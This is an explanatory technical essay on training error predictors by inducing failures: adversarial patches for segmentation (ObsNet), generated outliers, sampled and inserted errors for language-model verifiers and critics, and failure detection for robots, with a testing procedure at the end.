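Random masks and noise cause errors only when they happen to hit a weakness in the base model. An engineer can find these weaknesses directly by using the model's parameters to compute a change to an input that makes the model fail, or by generating objects it was never trained to recognize. Both methods work even if the base model makes no errors on its training set.

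### How an attack works

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model's answer wrong. Training a network uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attack leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

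x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values and each has a gradient of 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.02, the attack raises the loss by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the loss is cross-entropy, this lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 12%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the loss by only 0.02.

### Training ObsNet on attacked images

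ObsNet is the error predictor that Besnier and colleagues built for a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. They keep that network frozen and repeat these steps for the training images:

1. Choose a random shape at a random place in the image.
2. Compute the gradient and change only the pixels inside the shape.
3. Run the frozen network on the altered image and give each pixel an error label.
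4. Train ObsNet on the altered image and these labels with binary cross-entropy.

The altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) · Ω

where Ω is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. The loss counts each error twice on one dataset and three times on the other two. Attacked pixels that the network still gets right have an error label of 0.

ObsNet has the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. The attacks add computation only during training. At inference, ObsNet adds one pass, which takes about as much computation as running the segmentation network.

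When Besnier and colleagues instead trained the segmentation network on the attacked images, its mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes) fell from 49.6% to 41.6% on CamVid, a small dataset of street scenes.

### Results on scenes with unknown objects

Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet on three sets of street scenes containing objects that were absent from the training images.

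| Test images | Unknown objects | FPR at 95% TPR, no attacks | FPR at 95% TPR, attacks | AUROC, no attacks | AUROC, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | Animals pasted into photographs | 54.2% | 44.6% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| StreetHazards | Computer-generated objects in computer-generated scenes | 50.1% | 44.7% | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| BDD Anomaly | Real motorcycles and trains | 62.4% | 60.3% | 81.7% | 82.8% |

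The attacks help on all three datasets, but least on the only one with real unknown objects. On that dataset, ObsNet and an ensemble of three segmentation networks both get 60.3%, and softmax confidence gets 63.5%.

Pasted animals may also be unusually easy to find. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) left out a similar test set because models may overfit to the artificial look of pasted objects. ObsNet wasn't trained on pasted objects, but it did learn to flag patches that differ from their surroundings.

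These scores appear to count every wrong pixel as an error, including ordinary mistakes on familiar objects. On BDD Anomaly, a method with a nearly random AUROC of 53.1% has a precision-recall area of 88.0%. A random score's precision-recall area is roughly the share of positives, so the positives must be the correct pixels, and they must make up about 88% of all pixels, which is close to the segmentation network's accuracy of 87.0%.

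The motorcycles and trains account for few of those wrong pixels. *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) used the same test set but counted only the unknown objects as positives. One of its detectors had an AUROC of 87.7% and a precision-recall area of 1.0%, which suggests that unknown objects cover less than 1% of the pixels. The small improvement on BDD Anomaly therefore mostly concerns ordinary mistakes.

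### The shape of the attack matters

Besnier and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which pixels to attack on CamVid. They also compared attacks that lower the probability of the class the network predicts with attacks that raise the probability of a random other class. The table shows the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

| Attacked pixels | Lower the predicted class | Raise another class |
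|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Scattered pixels | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| Whole image | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| All pixels of one class | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Square patch | 47.4% | 45.5% |
| Random shape | 44.6% | 44.6% |

Attacking scattered pixels gave no benefit with one goal and did worse than no attack with the other. Inducing more errors is therefore not enough to improve the error predictor. The three attacks on connected or class-shaped regions worked much better, probably because unknown objects also occupy a distinct part of the scene.

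AUROC varies much less, from 89.1% without attacks to 90.9% with random shapes. The scattered attack that raised the false positive rate had an AUROC of 89.2%. The ranking of the three best attacks is also uncertain, because the table gives one figure for each and doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

Besnier and colleagues found that ε = 0.02 worked best on CamVid, although larger values still gave reasonable results. They measured this on the CamVid images with pasted animals, which are all test images. If they chose ε from those measurements, the final CamVid score is somewhat optimistic.

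### Do attacks help with ordinary errors?

Besnier and colleagues also tested ObsNet on the original CamVid images, without pasted animals. In a separate test, they attacked a square patch in each test image. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% TPR for both tests.

| Method | Ordinary errors | Images with an attacked patch |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 55.3% | 63.9% |
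| Monte Carlo dropout | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| ConfidNet | 52.2% | 58.4% |
| ObsNet trained with attacks | 47.7% | 42.1% |

(Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 50 times with different units switched off at random and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.)

ObsNet is the best method for ordinary errors, 4.5 points ahead of ConfidNet. But the comparison doesn't include an ObsNet trained without attacks, so the lead may come from ObsNet's design rather than the attacks. ObsNet is much larger than ConfidNet and takes the image and several intermediate layers as input. On the images with pasted animals, ObsNet without attacks was 6.7 points ahead of ConfidNet, and removing its connections to the intermediate layers raised its false positive rate from 54.2% to 81.3%. A design advantage of the same size would explain the whole lead on ordinary errors.

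The last column shows that ObsNet partly learned to detect the attacks themselves. Attacked patches made the task harder for every other method but easier for ObsNet. Detecting attacks, like detecting blur, is useless on unaltered images.

There is some reason to expect attacks to teach more than that. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial errors and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon. A simple case shows how both can occur because the boundary between two classes is close to an image. Suppose the image has 150,000 pixel values, the boundary is flat, and random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes the image across it 1% of the time. The boundary is then only 2.33σ away, while a typical noise vector is about 387σ long, so an attack in the right direction can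 reach the boundary with a change 0.6% as large as the noise.

*AdvCheck* (2023) reports a similar connection for mistakes on unaltered images. It detects adversarial examples from a network's local gradients, and the gradients of 500 misclassified CIFAR-10 training images resembled those of adversarial examples. This was a small test with one network, and the mistakes came from the training set. The result suggests that attacks can help predict natural errors near the decision boundary, but not errors the model makes with a wide margin.

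### Generating unknown objects

Hariat and colleagues trained ObsNet on generated images instead of attacked ones. Their generator, Robusta, turns a map of labelled regions into a photorealistic image. To create an unusual object, they added an unfamiliar shape, such as the outline of a cow, to the map and gave it the label of a known class. For the two datasets below, they used the label "car", so Robusta filled the shape with a car-like texture.

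They compared this with ObsNet trained with and without attacks, using DeepLab v3+ as the base model. Only pixels of unknown objects count as positives here.

| Test images and method | AUROC | Precision-recall area | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards: softmax confidence | 86.60% | 6.91% | 35.74% |
| StreetHazards: ObsNet, no attacks | 94.96% | 10.58% | 16.74% |
| StreetHazards: ObsNet, attacks | 95.37% | 10.91% | 15.78% |
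| StreetHazards: ObsNet, generated objects | 96.27% | 15.60% | 14.81% |
| BDD Anomaly: softmax confidence | 85.15% | 4.50% | 28.78% |
| BDD Anomaly: ObsNet, no attacks | 87.66% | 1.01% | 19.50% |
| BDD Anomaly: ObsNet, attacks | 88.16% | 1.71% | 21.71% |
| BDD Anomaly: ObsNet, generated objects | 96.86% | 5.53% | 14.51% |

On StreetHazards, attacks improved all three measures slightly. On BDD Anomaly, they improved two but raised the false positive rate from 19.50% to 21.71%. Both versions without generated objects had a smaller area under the precision-recall curve than softmax confidence, so the pixels they ranked highest were less often part of an unknown object. Generated objects did better than attacks on every measure on both datasets.

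Hariat and colleagues also trained a network to mark the generated objects directly, without using the base model's errors. On RoadAnomaly, a set of photographs of unusual road hazards such as giraffes and boats, ObsNet trained with attacks had an area under the precision-recall curve of 75.4%, compared with 70.3% for the network trained on generated objects and 28.0% for softmax confidence. The network trained on generated objects was better at finding whole objects, with an average F1 score of 48.2% compared with 45.1% for ObsNet. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are real. Training with attacks can therefore perform about as well as training on generated objects for some real hazards, although this test again did not include ObsNet trained without attacks.

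### Rebuilding the image from the prediction

Synthesize-then-compare methods also use a generator, but they run it when the system is in use. The base model predicts a class for every pixel, and the generator builds an image from those predictions. A comparison step then looks for differences between this image and the original. If the base model labels a cow as road, the generator paints road where the original shows a cow, and the difference is easy to detect. Mistakes between similar-looking classes are probably harder to find this way, because the rebuilt image may resemble the original.

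SynthCP, a method of this kind, gives only small improvements over softmax confidence for ordinary errors. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) tested it on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. Its AUPR-Error was 55.5% for one base model, compared with 50.3% for softmax confidence, and 50.0% for another, compared with 48.5%. On a different collection of street scenes, it was slightly worse than softmax confidence for the second model.

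Rahman and colleagues' own error predictor uses no generator and does better, at 67.8% and 57.8%. They train it together with the base model on the full training set, using right-or-wrong labels. But the base models had a mean IoU of only about 30% to 33% on test images, so they probably made many training errors. The result may not hold for a base model that fits its training data closely.

Shoeb and colleagues point out that rebuilding images is also slow, because the system has to predict, generate and compare for every frame. On a benchmark of road obstacles, an early rebuilding method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 37.7%, and a later one that rebuilds only the road reached 81.5%. The best method trained on examples of unknown objects reached 95.1%.

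### Which mistakes these methods favor

An error predictor trained on local attacks will tend to flag compact regions that look unfamiliar and lie near a boundary between classes. The random shape determines where the errors occur, and a small ε changes the base model's prediction mainly where the gap between the top two classes was already small. The training data contains far fewer failures that affect the whole scene, such as those caused by fog, and few familiar objects that the base model confidently mislabels, such as a truck that it always labels as a bus.

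Recent work on generated objects has found related problems. Most of it retrains the base model to recognize unknown objects instead of training a separate error predictor, so it provides only indirect evidence about methods like ObsNet.

A model trained on edited images may learn the signs of editing. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) warns that models trained on pasted objects may focus on the unnatural relation between object and background. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, note that pasted objects often have the wrong brightness or color, and that objects painted in by an image generator can have the wrong size or position. They generated training scenes with more realistic placement and varied weather, then retrained four detection methods on them. Average precision improved in 14 of 16 comparisons, with changes from −0.5 to +7.3 points. Realism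 seems to help, but part of the gain may come from the greater variety of scenes in the new images.

The setting of the generated images may matter more than the kinds of object in them. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to paint 90 kinds of unusual object into street scenes and trained object detectors to find them. The table shows average precision for one detector.

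| Training images | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated objects | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| A quarter of the altered images | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% |
| All the altered images | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% |

A quarter of the altered images gave most of the benefit. Removing the 20 kinds of object that also appear in the test sets lowered this detector's scores by at most 1.5 points, so it had learned to find objects it had never seen. For another detector, removing those 20 kinds lowered the LostAndFound score from 29.2% to 25.6%, and removing 20 others lowered it to 25.1%, so variety mattered more for that detector than a match with the test objects.

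All the detectors did much worse on RoadAnomaly than on RoadObstacle. The RoadObstacle images show small objects on the road from a driver's viewpoint, as the training images do. RoadAnomaly contains web photographs from other viewpoints, some with dense groups such as flocks of sheep. The detector with the largest network did best on RoadObstacle and worst on RoadAnomaly. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to its closer fit to the training data.

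They also found that generated objects need careful labelling. When asked to replace a car with something unusual, the generator sometimes painted another car. They used a second model to find 1,307 such cases. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. An error predictor would have the same problem, because a car that the model recognized correctly would count as an error if it were labelled "unknown object".

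Training on outlier examples remains very effective for finding road obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues report that RbA, the leading method on their obstacle benchmark, has an area under the precision-recall curve of 95.1% with outlier training and 87.9% without it. In their own tests, this training reduced the base model's mean IoU by 2.5 points. UEM, a separate module trained on outliers, reached 94.4% without changing the base model, so an add-on detector can perform almost as well.

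Large pretrained models can find some unknown objects without any induced errors. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses a general segmentation model to outline the road and treats low-confidence areas within it as possible obstacles. It then uses estimated depth to remove flat features such as manhole covers. The area under the precision-recall curve is 51.3% on RoadObstacle, compared with 15.7% for softmax confidence, but only 14.6% on RoadAnomaly, where softmax confidence gets 28.0%. The method has its own strong bias toward obstacles on the road, and many of the RoadAnomaly hazards are elsewhere.

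Zhu and colleagues found that training a classifier on outlier images, known as outlier exposure, can make ordinary errors harder to detect, and *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports the same problem. With ordinary training in one CIFAR-100 comparison, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 64.1% of errors. Outlier exposure raised the share of errors accepted by more than 7 percentage points, while a version that avoids suppressing features shared with the known classes raised it by only 0.6.

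*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but the classifier generalized less well to altered images of the classes it was trained on. A separate error predictor avoids this problem because the base model stays the same. The predictor can still give too much weight to unfamiliar-looking regions and too little to ordinary mistakes. To check for this, an engineer can train it with and without the induced errors and compare the two versions on unaltered images that contain only known classes.

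## Sampling and inserting wrong outputs

Language models and many robot controllers generate their outputs partly at random, so an engineer can run one unaltered input many times, grade each output and keep the wrong ones. This is less useful for an image classifier, which usually gives the same answer for the same photograph. If repeated runs yield too few errors, people or another model can write wrong outputs on purpose.

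### Many answers to one question

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and an engineer draws 20 independent answers. On average two are wrong, and the chance that none is wrong is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A thousand such questions yield about 2,000 errors, compared with about 100 if the engineer draws only one answer per question.

Accuracy usually varies between questions, which makes the extra errors less useful. For example, a model might always get 900 of the 1,000 questions right and always get the other 100 wrong. Its accuracy would also be 90%, and sampling 20 answers to each question would also yield 2,000 errors. But all of them would be on the same 100 questions, so the repeated errors would give no information about where else the model might fail.

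Most models fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the error labels of two answers to the same question, then k answers to each of n questions measure the model's error rate about as precisely as

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

answers to separate questions. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, 20 answers to one question are worth about 1.9 answers to different ones. They also share a topic and a wording, so a predictor can score well by memorizing the question. As with other related examples, all the answers to one question belong in the same fold.

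In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how failures were distributed across prompts. They ran the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from a safety test and counted unsafe responses as failures.

| | 5 responses per prompt | 150 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% |
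| Prompts with at least one unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 |

Sampling 150 responses per prompt instead of five gave about thirty times as many failures, but on only twice as many prompts, and 73% of prompts never failed. If every prompt had the same 7.5% failure rate, about 1,840 would have failed within five tries and practically all within 150. The count of 1,554 failing prompts may itself be too high, because an automated judge graded the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200. With 150 tries, one mistaken label is enough to count a prompt as failing.

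A few samples per prompt were enough to train a useful predictor. Broadwater and Broadwater trained one on the first five responses to each prompt, using only features of the prompt text, and ranked the 4,923 prompts that had not yet failed. With further sampling, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth failed, compared with 16.0% of all 4,923. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well. So for a fixed budget, spreading samples over more prompts will probably train a better predictor than drawing more samples per prompt.

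The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, also affects which errors appear. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common and produces more mistakes. If the deployed model always picks the most likely word, it would never make some of the sampled mistakes.

### Verifiers trained on sampled solutions

Researchers call an error predictor for written solutions a verifier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an influential early one as follows:

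1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes over 7,500 grade-school math problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each of these problems, or about 750,000 in all.
3. Label each solution by whether its final answer is correct.
4. Train the verifier for one pass over the solutions to estimate, after every word or word piece, the probability that the solution is correct.

For a new problem, the system samples 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest verifier score. With the full training set, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It did not help with small training sets, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the verifier overfitting to the correct answers.

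The generator's training stopped after two passes over the data to keep its solutions varied. In a test with 100 passes, the share of test problems that the generator solved in one attempt kept rising. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the generator became overconfident and its attempts grew more alike. Longer training would probably also have reduced its errors on the training problems, leaving fewer for the verifier to learn from. The same two-pass generator also answers the new problems, which avoids the risk of training a predictor on a half-trained model's errors and then applying it to the finished model, where those errors can be misleading.

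Sampling several outputs per input, instead of one, lets the verifier train on right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so it can't use the problem's difficulty to tell them apart. But it may still use superficial signs. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspect that verifiers often use coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Results got worse when the smaller of their two verifiers had more than 400 solutions to choose from, probably because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

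The labels also miss some errors, because a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets an error label of 0. This matters most when the verifier has to find the mistake, as in the ProcessBench test, where it must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores of 31.5 and 28.4 for two verifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of automatically labelled solutions. General language models prompted to judge the solutions scored higher, with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini.

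More recent work has found the same weakness. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on machine-made step labels had a very low F1, and the best verifier was trained with large-scale supervision of individual steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that finding the error in a flawed solution is generally harder than recognizing a correct one. Sampling produces wrong solutions with little effort, but a person or program still has to grade them in as much detail as the predictor needs.

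### Predicting failure before the answer

Sampled answers can also provide labels for a predictor that takes only the question as input. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers to each trivia question from a 52-billion-parameter language model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "knows" and 10 labelled "doesn't know" to the training data, which together act as a graded target of 2/3. They then gave the model one extra output and fine-tuned it to predict these labels.

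The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the model usually answers correctly from the rest.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school math problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The first four rows are the training tasks, so the math problems were new to both predictors. Training on more kinds of question helped on the math problems, and using 30 answers per trivia question did not make up for the lack of variety in the questions.

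Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether such a predictor learns about its own model or only about which questions are hard. They trained predictors for two models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. A's predictor gave an average probability of 46.3% that A would answer correctly on questions that only A got right, and 40.8% on questions that only B got right. B's predictor showed a similar difference, which suggests that both predictors had learned a small amount specific to their own model.

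In another experiment, the researchers had models judge whether a proposed answer was true. Answers sampled from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, while answers from elsewhere may be easier to classify. If so, training a predictor on wrong answers from another source gives it easier examples than the errors it needs to detect.

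### Writing errors to order

To insert an error, an engineer changes part of a correct output to make it wrong and labels the result 1. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains why this is useful for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. Natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models, and are expensive to label. When engineers insert the errors themselves, they know exactly which words are wrong.

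*Fact over Fiction* (2026) traces the method to a 2021 machine translation study that corrupted good sentences and had a language model rebuild them into fluent text with the wrong meaning. By 2023, other translation researchers were arguing that such errors differ fundamentally from the ones translation systems make.

Inserted errors, unlike sampled ones, are limited to the kinds people think of. *FormalRx* (2026) builds training data for a model that checks translations of mathematics into formal code. A language model received about 17,000 correct translations and a list of error types, and wrote 70,000 faulty versions. *FormalRx* then removed versions that failed to compile and used a second language model to check the rest against the same list, which left 52,521. These checks make the labels more accurate, but kinds of mistakes missing from the list are unlikely to enter the data.

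*GridAnchor* (2026) goes further and doesn't directly train its detector on the natural errors that do occur. The detector monitors several AI agents that run an energy system. Its training data come from corrupting one agent's message in one of eight ways, and they include the errors that follow when other agents react to the false message. Mistakes that an agent makes by itself on correct inputs have zero weight in the loss for detecting errors, because the designers can't control them and most leave no physical trace at the time of the check.

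Natural outputs can also contain several mistakes that affect one another, as *OptArgus* (2026) notes about language models that turn written problems into optimization programs. *OptArgus* inserts errors one at a time. To test on natural errors, it collected 484 programs from each of several models, but left out some of the strongest, such as GPT-5.4, because they would have made too few mistakes to study.

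Inserted errors can also be recognizable as edits, because an edited sentence may be longer or differ in style from the text around it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) asked language models to insert realistic errors into worked solutions. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked implausible. A predictor trained on such text could learn to detect the editing, much as one trained on blurred images can learn to detect blur. Also editing the correct outputs, without introducing errors, would reduce this risk.

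Two recent studies looked for such marks and found little evidence of them. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that one language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested them on errors inserted by two other models. On the main task, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This rules out a strong dependence on patterns specific to the first model, but all three models used the same list of error types, and their errors may have other patterns in common.

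*HALLMARK* (2026) compared invented citations with false citations found in real use, by title length, number of authors and year. For six of nine error types, the two groups did not differ significantly. But each type had only about 5 to 20 false citations from real use, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference.

### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that occurred naturally

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a language model that writes comments on errors in code. CriticGPT produces text instead of an error probability, but the researchers faced the same shortage of errors, since many of the answers they wanted it to criticize had no serious problem.

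In "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", paid contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs. They described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings became the training signal. Most of the training data came from altered code.

The tests used code with inserted bugs and code with natural bugs that a person had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

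The gap partly reflects differences between the two sets of bugs, because the human critics also did better on the natural bugs, which were easier to find and less severe. The natural set also excludes every bug that the first person missed. CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT is more informative. It was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

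Even so, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics trained with inserted bugs, according to an automated evaluation. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. Inserting bugs may have helped by making the labels more reliable as well as by supplying more errors.

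The CriticGPT team also tried sampled errors. For hard programming-contest problems, they sampled solutions from ChatGPT until some passed the tests and some failed. Contractors who saw critiques from an early version of CriticGPT were not significantly better at picking the solution that passed. That version couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions, although CriticGPT found far more inserted bugs than people did.

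### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

A good match between inserted and natural errors may not be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this with small language models that multiplied four-digit numbers and solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, two tasks where they could check every step. They wanted a model to notice its own mistakes as it worked, so they used the same network to do the task and detect errors.

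They first studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions. For multiplication, they wrote a program that imitated these mistakes. When it altered an addition step, it got a carry wrong half of the time and otherwise changed the result another way, such as by replacing one or two digits. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each wrong step with a sentence admitting the mistake, then the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction but not the wrong step.

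The program's errors closely imitated natural ones. For each of 100 natural errors per model, the program generated 10,000 wrong versions of the same step, and the exact natural error appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Recognition was still lower for natural errors than for generated ones.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
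|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

A sibling of the tested model, trained only on correct solutions, produced the natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that the inserted ones did not capture.

The choice of steps probably explains much of this. Suppose a model would get 95% of steps right. If the program changes steps at random, the model's own result will differ from the inserted one in about 95% of cases, and the model can learn to detect the difference. But natural errors occur at steps the model tends to get wrong, so its own result may match the mistake. This fits another of their findings, that on multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it recognized an error without correcting it, it almost always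 repeated the same wrong step.

An error predictor built on a different model may have different blind spots and be less affected by this problem. The study didn't test that, and its models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It does show that inserted errors must occur where the base model goes wrong, not just look like natural errors.

Detectors trained on inserted errors can find natural ones. *HalluGen* (2025) studies image restoration, in which a model reconstructs a clean image from a poor measurement and may add false details. The researchers trained a small detector on 4,350 images, including some with deliberately inserted false details.

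| Test images | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added details that contradict the measurement | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Added details consistent with the measurement | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Outputs of real restoration models | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The detector is clearly better than chance on real outputs, but it does worse on them than on either kind of added detail. An engineer who had tested it only on the synthetic images would have overestimated how well it works on real outputs.

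*HalluPeer* provides the most favorable evidence. The researchers read 1,161 real peer reviews from another conference and found 20 with genuine errors. A detector trained only on inserted errors flagged all 20. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 252, so only about one flagged review in 14 contained an error. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 86%. The errors were made by reviewers, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would find a language model's errors.

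These results are hard to compare because the tests differ in more than the source of the errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination tests into natural ones, synthetic ones, and a middle group in which a model makes the mistakes itself under conditions meant to provoke them. They argue that a score reflects both the detector and the test, and that scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests are similar enough.

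### Failure data for robots

A robot's output is a sequence of movements, and an engineer can label a whole attempt at a task as a success or a failure. Recording failures takes time and may damage equipment, and a robot can fail in too many ways to list. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that required collecting about 2,000 attempts on a real robot. The paper introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successes.

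A model learns what the camera images and robot positions look like during successful demonstrations, and gives a high score to anything unusual. An alarm threshold is then set for each moment of the task, using further successful attempts, so that at most a fixed share of new successful attempts should ever trigger the alarm.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best of several scoring methods in each test, so a single method chosen in advance would probably score somewhat lower. logpZO, which estimates how likely an observation is, did best most often.

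Such a detector can catch a failure that nobody has recorded, but it also tends to flag unfamiliar situations. When Xu and colleagues had a robot fold a towel that was crumpled and had a spatula beside it, thresholds set on ordinary attempts sometimes led to nearly every attempt being flagged, including the successful ones. The detector is also likely to miss a failure that looks like an ordinary attempt.

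*SAFE* (2025) uses recorded failures to train a failure detector for general-purpose robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector is a small network trained on the robot model's internal activations from both successful and failed attempts. The table shows its AUROC on simulated tasks it had not trained on, averaged over four combinations of robot model and test.

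| Detector | Trained on failures? | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simpler of two networks | Yes | 78.0% |
| LogpZO, adapted to use failures | Yes | 71.0% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled gripper commands | No | 70.8% |

logpZO had the same failure data as *SAFE* but did about as well as a measure that needs no training, so failure data alone does not explain *SAFE*'s lead. Another measure that uses no failure data checks whether successive movement plans are consistent. It applies to only three of the four combinations, where it averaged 73.7%, compared with 79.5% for *SAFE*. Neither study trained the same detector with and without failures, which would show directly how much the failures contribute.

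Recorded failures can also contain misleading cues. In one of the simulators, a successful attempt ends when the robot finishes, while a failed one runs until time is up, so a detector could separate them perfectly by elapsed time alone. To prevent this, *SAFE* scored every attempt at a task after the same amount of time, set by the shortest attempt.

The robots in these experiments failed often, so failures were easy to collect. The three robot models in that simulator succeeded on 54%, 60% and 85% of attempts. In the other simulator, the researchers dropped a task with a 98% success rate because failures were too rare.

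On a real robot, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and no detector exceeded an AUROC of 64% on new tasks. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. When detectors perform this poorly on new tasks, recording a few failures of the new task may help more than adding failures from other tasks.

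## Checking which mistakes the predictor anticipates

An error predictor's score depends on which mistakes the test set contains. Suppose an engineer trains one on corrupted images. At the chosen threshold, it catches 95% of the base model's errors on degraded inputs but only 20% of look-alike confusions, in which the base model mistakes one familiar thing for another in a clear picture. A test set of corrupted images contains only the first kind of error, so the measured catch rate is 95%, but the rate in use may be far lower.

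| Kind of error | Share of errors in use | Caught | Contribution to overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Look-alike confusion | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| All | 100% | | 35% |

Catching every error on degraded inputs would raise the overall share of errors caught by only one point, to 36%, while catching 40% of the look-alike confusions would raise it to 51%. The engineer can't see where to improve the predictor without measuring each kind of error separately.

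### The test procedure

1. Before collecting any errors for training, set aside labelled inputs from the setting where the system will run. Nobody may use them to train or tune either model.
2. Run the final version of the base model on these inputs, unaltered, and record its errors. Errors from sibling models are no substitute, because siblings partly fail on other inputs.
3. Sort the errors by kind without looking at the predictor's scores.
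4. Using other data, choose a threshold that flags an affordable share of correct outputs, such as 5%.
5. For each kind, report how many errors the predictor catches and how many there were.
6. Repeat step 5 with the base model's own confidence, at a threshold that flags the same share of correct outputs.

The last step can reverse the conclusion. If softmax confidence caught 60% of the errors on degraded inputs and 45% of the look-alike confusions, it would catch 48% of all errors, compared with the predictor's 35%. Softmax confidence also needs no training.

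The engineer should also count false alarms separately for each kind of input. A predictor that flags every blurred image catches every error on blurred images, but if the base model gets 70% of those images right, 70% of the flags are false alarms.

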